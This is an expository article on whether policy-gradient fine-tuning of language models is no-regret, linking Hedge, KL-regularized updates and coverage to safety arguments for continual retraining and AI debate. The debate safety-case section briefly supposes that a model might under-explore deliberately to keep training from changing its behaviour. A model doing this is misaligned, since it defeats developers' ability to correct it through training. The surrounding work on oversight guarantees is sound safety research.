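# Is policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models a no-regret algorithm?

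## What are regret and policy-gradient fine-tuning?

Policy-gradient fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model writes responses to prompts, a procedure scores each response, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers use it to train models to follow instructions and to improve at mathematics and programming.

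Regret is a measure from online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies repeated decisions made without knowing what comes next. It is the difference between what the best single choice would have earned over a period and what the learner earned. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per decision shrinks to zero over time, whatever the rewards turn out to be. One common form of fine-tuning closely resembles multiplicative weights, a classical no-regret algorithm. Whether this form of fine-tuning is also no-regret depends on exactly how regret and policy-gradient fine-tuning are defined.

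### Regret

Online learning proceeds in rounds. In round $t$ the learner holds a policy $\pi_t$, which is a list of probabilities over the available options. The environment assigns a reward $r_t(a)$ to every option $a$, and the learner draws an option $a_t$ and collects $r_t(a_t)$. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, give the standard definition of expected regret against an option $a$ after $T$ rounds:

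$$R_T(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r_t(a) - r_t(a_t)\big)\right]$$

The fixed option $a$ that the learner is compared against is called the comparator. "Regret" alone means the maximum of $R_T(a)$ over all options $a$. Allowing fixed mixtures of options as comparators does not change this maximum, because a mixture's total reward is a weighted average of the options' totals and so cannot exceed the best of them.

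Take two options, A and B, and three rounds:

| Round | Reward of A | Reward of B | Learner's probability of A | Learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | | 1.1 |

The learner moved towards A after A was rewarded, then started to move back. B is the best fixed option, with a total reward of 2. The learner's total is 1.1, so its regret is 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, or 0.3 per round.

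A player who chose A once and then B twice would have earned 3, more than by choosing B every round, and would have had a regret of −1. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) describes a stricter measure, dynamic regret, whose comparator may pick a new option every round. In the example, dynamic regret is 1.9. Without further assumptions, no learner can keep dynamic regret small. Suppose a coin flip decides in each round which of two options gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. The best sequence in hindsight earns $T$, while every learner earns $T/2$ on average. *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* explains that, in general, minimizing regret is hopeless unless the comparator sequences are restricted, and that the usual restriction is to a single decision repeated every round.

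An algorithm is no-regret if its regret $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$ on every bounded sequence of rewards, so that $R_T/T$ goes to zero. A no-regret algorithm can still have more regret than another algorithm for many rounds. For example, an algorithm with regret $2\sqrt{T}$ has a regret of 200 after 10,000 rounds, while one with regret $0.01T$, which is not no-regret, has only 100. The first algorithm has lower regret only after round 40,000.

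To measure regret "in hindsight", the formula holds the observed rewards fixed and calculates what another choice would have earned. If an adversary reacts to the learner's earlier choices, a learner who had played B all along would have met different rewards, and the formula ignores this. *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (2014), citing earlier work, calls the standard measure completely inadequate against such adversaries. Under a definition that accounts for the reaction, regret can grow in proportion to $T$ for any algorithm unless one limits what the adversary may do.

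### What may change and what the learner sees

Two properties of the environment matter a great deal for what an algorithm can guarantee.

One difference between definitions of regret is whether the reward function stays the same. Fixed-reward regret is regret when $r_t$ is the same function in every round, or when the rewards come from a fixed distribution (the stochastic setting). Adversarial regret is regret when $r_t$ may change in any way from round to round. A guarantee on adversarial regret makes no assumption about where the rewards come from, so there need not be an actual adversary.

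The other is feedback. Under full feedback, the learner sees the reward of every option after each round. Under sampled feedback, which most papers call bandit feedback, it sees only the reward of the option it drew. The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, where a gambler who pulls one arm learns nothing about what the others would have paid. In the table above, a learner with full feedback finds out in round 1 that A was worth 1 and B was worth 0. A learner with sampled feedback that draws B finds out only that B was worth 0, and has to draw A in a later round to learn what A is worth.

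### Fine-tuning as a repeated choice

Fine-tuning fits this setting fairly well. A prompt $x$ is drawn from some distribution $\mu$, the model samples a response $y$ from its policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's weights, and the response receives a score $r(x,y)$. The score may come from a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the response usually does not determine the next prompt and that the score applies to the response as a whole, so a problem with thousands of word-by-word choices can be treated as a one-step bandit. Multi-turn tasks fit this description less well and can be modelled with a longer horizon instead.

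The options are then complete responses, and the feedback is sampled. Nobody scores every text that the model could have written.

A softmax policy turns scores called logits into probabilities. In the simplest version every pair of prompt and response has a logit of its own:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta_{x,y})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\theta_{x,y'})}$$

Much of the theory concerns this version, called tabular because its parameters form a table. A real language model computes all the logits from one shared set of weights. It applies the softmax to one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and multiplies the resulting probabilities.

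The quantity to maximize is the expected reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

and the plain policy gradient, REINFORCE, climbs it by gradient ascent on $\theta$. The difficulty is that $\theta$ enters through the probabilities of the responses and not through their scores. For a single prompt, $J$ is the sum over responses of $\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$, so its gradient is the sum of $r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, this sum is itself an average over the model's own draws:

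$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

We can therefore estimate the gradient by drawing some responses, scoring them and averaging. Suppose a tabular model draws a response that had probability 0.2, the score is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The logit of that response rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, and the logit of every other response falls by 0.1 times its own probability.

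These estimates are noisy, so practitioners usually subtract a baseline $b$, such as the average score in the batch, from the score $r$ and use the difference, called the advantage, in place of $r$. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over responses sampled from the policy.

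Many recipes also hold the model near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over responses from the current one. The KL-penalized objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = J(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\,\big(\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

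If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and the current policy puts 0.8 on one of them, the divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. In most older recipes, the reference is the base model (the pretrained model from which fine-tuning starts) and never changes. Other recipes reset it now and then to the latest policy.

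The likeness to multiplicative weights depends on the KL term, which some developers leave out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the training of GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and Lambert reports that many adaptations of the method to reasoning tasks omit the KL penalty.

Two refinements of REINFORCE are the most widely used in practice. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) for robotics and video games. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples and adds clipping, which removes the incentive to move any probability ratio beyond a set interval. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the extra network that PPO trains to supply a baseline and instead computes the baseline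 from the scores of a group of responses to the same prompt.

### Coverage

Because feedback is sampled, a model can improve on a prompt only if it sometimes draws a good response to it. With scores of 0 or 1 and no baseline, a batch without a single correct answer gives a REINFORCE gradient of exactly zero. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure how serious this is with a number they call response coverage. Let $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ be the set of highest-scoring responses to prompt $x$. Then

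$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\mid x)}\right]$$

The fraction is the expected number of draws needed to get an optimal response, and $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ is its average over prompts. A smaller number means better coverage. Suppose the base model answers one of two equally common prompts correctly half the time and the other 1% of the time. The expected numbers of draws are 2 and 100, so $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ is 51. The hard prompt accounts for nearly all of this, which is typical of an average of reciprocals.

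Coverage also gives a benchmark that involves no training, in which one draws $N$ responses from the base model and keeps the best. As Huang and colleagues note, the chance that none of them is optimal is at most $\mathcal{C}/N$, so in the example 5,100 draws per prompt are enough to bring it below 1%. A training method that needs far more samples than this uses its base model inefficiently.

### What counts as a round

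In the definition of regret, $T$ is the number of rounds. In a training run there are several things one could count. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyze the cleanest case, in which each round consists of one prompt, one sampled response and one update. Large runs pull these apart. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents the training of R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek produced by applying GRPO directly to a base model. The run had 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions with 16 responses per question. The system generated responses in batches of 8,192 and split each batch into 16 updates, and every 400 updates it replaced the reference policy with the latest one. The other counts follow by arithmetic:

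| Possible meaning of "round" | What it contains | Number in the run |
|---|---|---|
| A response | one draw and one score | about 5.3 million |
| A prompt | 16 responses | 332,800 |
| An update | 32 prompts | 10,400 |
| A generation batch | 16 updates | 650 |
| A reference period | 400 updates | 26 |

If an algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, its average regret per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 20 times larger at 26 rounds than at 10,400.

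The right way to count rounds depends on the claim. Regret adds up the rewards of policies that the learner actually used. R1-Zero's optimizer passed through 15 intermediate policies between generation batches, and the system drew no training responses from them, so the generation batch is the natural round for a claim about rewards collected. For a theorem about KL-penalized steps away from the latest policy, the natural round is the reference period. Huang and colleagues build their analysis this way, with an outer loop that resets the reference and an inner loop of many gradient steps. Part of the ambiguity disappears when each generation batch is used for exactly one update, as in the experiments of *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), where a batch is 8 prompts with 8 responses each and a run lasts 300 or 400 updates.

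For R1-Zero, the sensible comparator is one policy for all prompts, rather than a separate decision problem with its own regret for each prompt. The run made 1.6 passes over its data, which implies roughly 208,000 different questions, so a typical question came up once or twice. An algorithm cannot learn much about a problem in two rounds, so whatever the model learns on one prompt has to carry over to others.

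If a round is an update, its reward function is the average score over that update's 32 questions, so the function changes from round to round even though the grading rule doesn't. The variation is mild because the questions are drawn at random from the same pool. Part of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis covers a harsher case, in which an adversary may pick the prompts. Even then, each prompt has a single correct answer that stays fixed during training, so the adversary can't control the grading.

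### Why success on a fixed reward is the weaker property

A reward function that never changes is one kind of bounded sequence, so any algorithm that is no-regret on every bounded sequence is also no-regret on this one. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that such algorithms learn optimal policies in fixed environments. But an algorithm that learns optimal policies in fixed environments may not be no-regret on every bounded sequence, and one of their examples shows why.

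Two players each show heads or tails in each of T rounds. The learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. Suppose the opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Always playing heads earns 0.4T − 0.6T = −0.2T, and always playing tails earns 0.2T. A learner that tries both sides a few times and then always plays the one that did better will settle on heads and end near −0.2T. Its regret is about 0.2T − (−0.2T) = 0.4T, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the opponent always showed heads, the reward for each side would never change, and the same learner's regret would stop growing after the trial period.

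Guarantees for policy gradients often assume a fixed reward distribution. For example, Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves that the regret of softmax policy gradient grows at most like the squared logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof requires a learning rate that is small enough relative to the gaps in average reward between the best option and the others, and slightly smaller when there are more rounds. This is a strong result for a fixed reward distribution, but it does not extend to rewards that change arbitrarily, where the best option in one round may be the worst in the next and there are no stable gaps on which to base the learning rate.

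If the reward function is always $r$ and $J^\star$ is the highest achievable expected reward, then $R_T/T$ equals $J^\star$ minus the average of $J(\pi_t)$ over the run. This is the expected shortfall from the optimum of a policy picked at random from the run, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu state some of their guarantees for such a policy. Developers generally keep the last policy, which can be better or worse than the average one. In the adversarial setting, where rewards can change, low regret means that the learner kept up with the best fixed policy over the whole sequence, but it may be a poor guide to how the final policy would do on any particular reward.

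Rewards do change during real training runs, though rarely in an adversarial way. The second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 updates, and the developers included rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400. Regret over that stage would compare the model's total reward with that of the single policy that earns the most in total before and after that change.

The title question therefore splits into two:

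- **On a fixed reward:** does the average of $J^\star - J(\pi_t)$ go to zero, and how many updates and samples does this take for a base model with given coverage?
- **On changing rewards:** does regret against the best fixed policy grow more slowly than $T$ for every bounded sequence $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_T$?

For each of them, we must state whether the feedback is full or sampled and what the update rule is. The rule may be an exact KL-penalized step, a REINFORCE step on a table of logits, or a clipped step on a neural network's weights.

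## Why would a regret bound matter for supervising AI systems?

People can't check everything a capable AI system does, so safety researchers look for guarantees that come from the training process. Two of their arguments would use a regret bound. In one, developers keep retraining a deployed model, and the bound limits the total damage the model does while it adapts to new situations. In the other, developers train two models against each other in a debate, and the bound shows that the pair ends up near an equilibrium of the game, where honesty is supposed to be the best strategy. Both arguments need a bound on adversarial regret, because the deployed model's inputs and each debater's opponent change over time.

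### Low stakes and continual retraining

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano put forward the retraining argument in 2021. It applies to low-stakes settings, where no small number of decisions matters much and nothing irreversible can happen before the developers have gathered new data and retrained. The goal is a total utility within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$ of what an aligned model would have achieved. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, quote the bound in this form. Its symbols have the following meanings:

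- $T$ is the number of decisions that the system makes.
- $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can change total utility, including its later consequences.
- $k$ is the latency of retraining. A decision at time $t+k$ can draw on training data up to time $t$.
- $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor that does not depend on the other three.

Suppose that $\rho$ is 1, $k$ is 100 and the hidden constant is 1. After a million decisions, the bound is 100,000, a tenth of the worst possible loss, $\rho T$. After 10,000 decisions, it equals the worst possible loss, so it is uninformative. In general, the bound as written is informative only once $T$ exceeds $k^2$.

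The argument itself is short. Let $y_t$ be the system's output at time $t$ and $y_t^\star$ the output of an aligned model in the same situation. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at time $t$ and behaves in an aligned way ever after. Outputting $y_t$ and then becoming aligned is the same as having output $y_t$ and now outputting $y_{t+1}^\star$, so on average $U_t(y_t) = U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^\star)$. Neighbouring terms therefore cancel in the following sum, and only the first and last remain:

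$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U_t(y_t^\star) - U_t(y_t)\big) = U_1(y_1^\star) - U_T(y_T)$$

The left-hand side is regret, with $U_t$ as the reward function. The right-hand side is what we lose by using this system instead of one aligned from the start. The two are equal even when the environment reacts to the system, because $U_t$ includes the later consequences of each output.

The regret bound holds even if future inputs don't resemble past ones. The system may do badly for a while after the inputs change, but the bound limits its total regret over all such periods.

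The $\sqrt{T}$ comes from a standard proof for gradient descent, which works for convex losses. A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Let $w_t$ be the parameters in round $t$, $g_t$ the gradient of that round's loss $\ell_t$, $\eta$ the learning rate and $w^\star$ the comparator. The step $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_t$ changes the squared distance to the comparator as follows:

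$$\|w_{t+1}-w^\star\|^2 = \|w_t-w^\star\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t-w^\star) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

Convexity gives $\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w^\star) \le g_t\cdot(w_t-w^\star)$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of $\ell_t$ at $w_t$. So whenever the learner does much worse than the comparator $w^\star$, the gradient step moves it closer to $w^\star$, which can't go on for long because the distance can't fall below zero. Summing over all $T$ rounds bounds the regret by $D^2/(2\eta) + \eta G^2T/2$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $D$ is the initial distance to $w^\star$, and $G$ is the largest gradient norm. With the best choice of $\eta$, the bound is $DG\sqrt{T}$.

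Christiano notes that the proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex and the gradient can point away from a much better set of weights. Christiano still expected something similar to hold, because whatever gradient descent fails to find is unavailable to the aligned and the unaligned model alike. On this view, the relevant regret is measured against the best model that training can find, provided that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The argument is heuristic, and Christiano offered to revise it if experiments contradicted it.

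The choice of comparator is a separate difficulty. *Online guarantees and AI control*, another piece by Christiano on Arbital, describes a predictor that is as good overall as any human and far better at predicting some trivial detail. Its gains on that detail can offset errors on important predictions, so it can keep making those errors without ever having high regret against a human. Low stakes limit the harm from each error but do not prevent the errors. A better comparator would be an improved version of the predictor, such as a person who consults it and overrides it on important questions.

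For this reason, the low-stakes argument compares the model with an aligned model of the same competence. But that comparator changes as the model learns, whereas ordinary regret uses a fixed one. Christiano thought similar methods could handle a comparator defined as a modification of the current model. He also thought the comparator could be a single aligned model as competent as the final one, though this would probably be harder.

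The argument also assumes a perfect training objective. If the trained system still errs in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases because the reward is imperfect, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of $O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T)$. The second term grows in proportion to $T$. With $\varepsilon'$ at 1% and the numbers above, it exceeds the first term after 100 million decisions, and the bound on the average loss per decision never falls below 0.01.

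### Two no-regret players and the equilibrium of a debate

Debate, a method of supervision that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to produce better rewards. For example, one model might write a large change to a program while another looks for bugs in it. They argue until the dispute narrows to something a human judge can check, such as which version of a library is in use. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss.

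A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Theorists of debate try to design rules under which the players are honest at equilibrium, but this helps only if training gets near an equilibrium. If both players are no-regret, their average policies approach one. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published this result in 1999, according to *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024).

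To prove it, let $u(p,q)$ be the expected payoff to player 1 when the players use policies $p$ and $q$. Player 2 receives $-u(p,q)$. After $T$ rounds their regrets are

$$R^{(1)}_T = \max_p \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p,q_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t,q_t), \qquad R^{(2)}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t,q_t) - \min_q \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(p_t,q)$$

When we add them, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel. Expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so the average of $u(p,q_t)$ over the rounds is $u(p,\bar q)$, where $\bar q$ is player 2's average policy. The same holds for player 1's average policy $\bar p$. Dividing by $T$ gives

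$$\max_p u(p,\bar q) - \min_q u(\bar p,q) = \frac{R^{(1)}_T + R^{(2)}_T}{T}$$

The payoff $u(\bar p,\bar q)$ lies between the two terms on the left, so neither player can gain more than the right-hand side by switching from its average policy. If both players are no-regret, the right-hand side goes to zero. For example, if each player has a regret of 200 after 10,000 rounds, neither can gain more than 0.04. A policy's exploitability is the amount an opponent could gain by best-responding to it.

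Fixed-reward guarantees would be no use here. Each player's reward function depends on the other's current policy, which changes with every update.

The proof requires the payoff function to stay the same throughout, so the judge should not change during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) meets this condition by using a frozen judge in its experiments. The game need not be exactly zero-sum. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) proves that if the two payoffs sum to at most $\delta$, no player can gain more than $2\delta$ in the limit. With more than two players, no-regret learning is not generally guaranteed to lead to a Nash equilibrium, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) acknowledges. The theorem concerns average policies, not final ones, though one could use an average policy by picking a saved checkpoint at random for each debate.

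The most developed debate protocol needs a slightly different equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into so many hard subclaims that neither side can locate the flaw. In the protocol, a prover breaks the question into subclaims and an estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine and earns reward by showing that the estimator's probability was off in a particular direction. A human judges the last step. The guarantee is for Stackelberg equilibria, where the prover commits to a policy first and the estimator responds as well as it can.

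The average-policy theorem covers this case too. For any prover policy $p$,

$$\min_q u(p,q) \;\le\; u(p,\bar q) \;\le\; \min_q u(\bar p,q) + \frac{R^{(1)}_T+R^{(2)}_T}{T}$$

so no other commitment would do much better than $\bar p$ against a best-responding estimator. (To apply the guarantee, we also have to assume that its set of allowed strategies includes mixtures.) Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise making several updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. This fits the theorem well. An estimator that best-responds in every round has zero or negative regret, which leaves only the prover's regret to worry about.

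How close training must get to equilibrium depends on how fragile the arguments are. An argument is $s$-stable if an error probability of at most $e$ in each subclaim makes its conclusion wrong with probability at most $se$. For example, the claim that most studies support a drug has $s = 4$ when two thirds of them do. For arguments with $d$ levels of subclaims, the prover answers correctly with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$ if the players are within $\varepsilon/s^{d+1}$ of equilibrium and the prover can nearly always find an $s$-stable argument whose subclaims it can answer. With $s = 4$ and $d = 3$, this guarantee gives 95% accuracy only if the distance is below 0.00004. If each player's regret after $T$ rounds were $2\sqrt{T}$, getting that close would take about ten billion rounds, so a regret bound can be true and still be far too weak for the safety argument.

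The number of possible arguments is also a problem. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a repeated game whose options are all the sentences of a given length. The number of options, $N$, may be $2^{1000}$. Regret can still be as low as $O(\sqrt{T\log N})$, which is manageable, but no computer can list that many options. Even with an oracle that returns the best response to the opponent's past play, efficient algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{N}$ in the worst case. If the oracle can also optimize after random noise is added to the rewards, they can achieve $O(\sqrt{T\log N})$ again. In practice a language model has to serve as the oracle, and nobody has shown that it finds best responses.

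### What the debate safety case assumes about training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketch one for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The isolation is meant to keep the stakes low. During deployment, the developers continue to use debates to score the agent's answers and actions, and they retrain it every $k$ steps.

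Both regret arguments thus have a place in the sketch, but its authors do not have a regret bound for the initial debate training. They need to show that training reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any other policy. In its place they use a chain of claims:

| Claim | Support in the sketch | What the authors concede |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient models at an approximate global equilibrium exist | A proof about the debate protocol | The protocol was still forthcoming |
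| Training reached a local equilibrium | Shrinking returns from training and reasonable-looking outputs | No specific gap |
| Training can find a global equilibrium in realistic time | Fast algorithms for games small enough to write as a table | Debate is not such a game, and gradient descent may take too long |
| Insufficient exploration is the main way to end up elsewhere | None | "Mostly a hunch"; gradient descent might also get stuck in a local minimum |
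| The models explored enough | Exploration guarantees | They do not know how to obtain robust ones |

An exploration guarantee is evidence that the debating models are not missing out on high reward from untried strategies. The paper calls the lack of such a guarantee a major gap. The gap matters because a training curve levels off both when the debaters have found their best strategies and when they have stopped finding better ones. A model might even under-explore deliberately to keep training from changing its behaviour.

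A proof that training is no-regret would make most of this chain unnecessary. Regret compares the learner with every policy, including those it never tried, so low regret for both players implies an approximate global equilibrium. The proof would have to hold for sampled feedback and for the training developers actually run.

Without a regret bound, developers can look for indirect evidence. Buhl and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the returns from further exploration, or drawing many samples from a trusted model to see how much reward more search would find. They also suggest training the estimator further while holding the prover fixed, which tests the prover's exploitability. A large fall in the prover's reward would show that the pair was not at equilibrium. A steady reward would be weaker evidence that the pair was at equilibrium, because the extra training may have failed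 to find the estimator's best response.

The first claim in the table now has better support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published the protocol, and in July 2026 they corrected an error in its main theorem. They prove that for every prover there is an estimator that can compete with it using limited extra computation. The proof builds this estimator by online gradient descent on a table of probabilities, where the losses are convex. This shows that a good estimator exists, but not that fine-tuning a neural network would find it. Their conclusions about training assume a method that converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

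The claims about convergence have advanced much less. UK AISI's alignment team wrote in its 2025 research agenda that learning theory has results on when training gets close to the optimum, but only if everything is convex. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described the field as "pretty far from such results" for the exploration problem in today's models. Irving and Pfau are now among the founders of Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 to work on alignment theory. Its founders write that guarantees of convergence to safe behaviour exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. They plan to assume certain properties of the training process, prove safety from those assumptions, and make actual training match them as closely as they can, rather than prove convergence for neural networks.

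## When does KL-regularized fine-tuning match multiplicative weights?

KL-regularized fine-tuning is the same algorithm as multiplicative weights, or Hedge, if the KL penalty measures distance from the latest policy and the learner solves each round's problem exactly with full feedback. Hedge's bound on adversarial regret then applies. Many recipes instead measure distance from the base model. With a fixed penalty strength, their regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds, even when the reward never changes.

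### The exact update

Take a single prompt and drop it from the notation. In round $t$ the learner holds the policy $\pi_t$ and sees the reward $r_t(y)$ of every response $y$. As its next policy it chooses the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r_t(y) - \frac{1}{\eta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

This is the KL-penalized objective with the latest policy as the reference and $\beta = 1/\eta$. A large $\eta$ means a weak penalty and a big step.

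We can guess the solution and then check it. The guess is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r_t(y)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{y'} \pi_t(y')\,e^{\eta r_t(y')}$$

where the normalizer $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an identity that does most of the work from here on:

$$\eta\, r_t(y) = \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} + \log Z_t$$

If we substitute this for $r_t(y)$ in the objective, the terms with $\pi_t$ cancel, and for any policy $\pi$ the objective equals

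$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z_t - \frac{1}{\eta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{t+1})$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are equal, so $\pi_{t+1}$ is the unique maximizer. This update is exactly the Hedge rule, which multiplies each probability by the exponential of the scaled reward and then renormalizes.

Suppose three responses have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 0.5, and $\eta$ is 1. Multiplying each probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, gives weights of 0.5, 0.82 and 0.33, which sum to 1.65. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The third response's probability barely changes because its factor, $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, nearly equals the sum.

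Repeating the rule from a starting policy $\pi_1$ gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s(y)\Big)$$

The policy therefore depends on past rewards only through each response's total reward. For a tabular softmax policy, each round adds $\eta\, r_t(y)$ to the logit of $y$. With many prompts, the same rule applies to each prompt separately, as long as the policy on one prompt can change without affecting the others.

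### The regret bound

Let $\pi^\star$ be any fixed comparator and let the rewards lie between 0 and 1. Averaging the logarithmic identity over $\pi^\star$ gives

$$\eta \sum_y \pi^\star(y)\,r_t(y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{t+1}) + \log Z_t$$

The left-hand side is $\eta$ times the comparator's reward in round $t$. To compare it with the learner's reward, we need an upper limit on $\log Z_t$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, supplies one:

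$$\log Z_t \le \eta\sum_y \pi_t(y)\,r_t(y) + \frac{\eta^2}{8}$$

Combining the two and dividing by $\eta$ bounds the learner's shortfall in a single round:

$$\sum_y \big(\pi^\star(y)-\pi_t(y)\big)\,r_t(y) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{t+1})}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{8}$$

When we add up all $T$ rounds, the divergences cancel except for the first and the last, and the last one only helps. So

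$$R_T \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The proof follows the earlier one for gradient descent, with the KL divergence in place of squared distance. It requires only that the rewards stay within their range, so it still holds if an adversary chooses $r_t$ after seeing $\pi_t$.

If $D = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_1)$ is the starting divergence, the step size that minimizes the bound is $\eta = \sqrt{8D/T}$, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{TD/2}$. If the comparator always gives one response that had probability 0.01 at the start, then $D = \log 100 \approx 4.6$. After 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 152, or about 0.015 per round.

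Pretraining helps by reducing $D$. Suppose the starting policy instead spread its probability evenly over all texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. For a comparator that always gives one of these texts, $D$ would be about 11,500, and the bound after 10,000 rounds would be about 7,600, three quarters of the worst possible regret. A base model that gives a correct answer 1% of the time gives a far smaller bound, even if it spreads that 1% over millions of wordings. If the wordings earn equal rewards, the comparator can be the base model restricted to correct answers, and $D$ is again $\log 100$.

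The step size has to shrink as the planned number of rounds grows. With a constant $\eta$, the second term of the bound is proportional to $T$, so the theorem no longer shows that the algorithm is no-regret. A learner that does not know $T$ in advance can run in stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... rounds, restarting from $\pi_1$ each time with the best $\eta$ for that stretch. This multiplies the bound by at most 3.5.

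### A reward that never changes

On a fixed reward the second term disappears. To see why, average the logarithmic identity over the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ instead of the comparator. This gives $\log Z_t = \eta J(\pi_{t+1}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{t+1}\|\pi_t)$, which is at most $\eta J(\pi_{t+1})$. Using this limit in place of Hoeffding's lemma, we get

$$J^\star - J(\pi_{t+1}) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{t+1})}{\eta}$$

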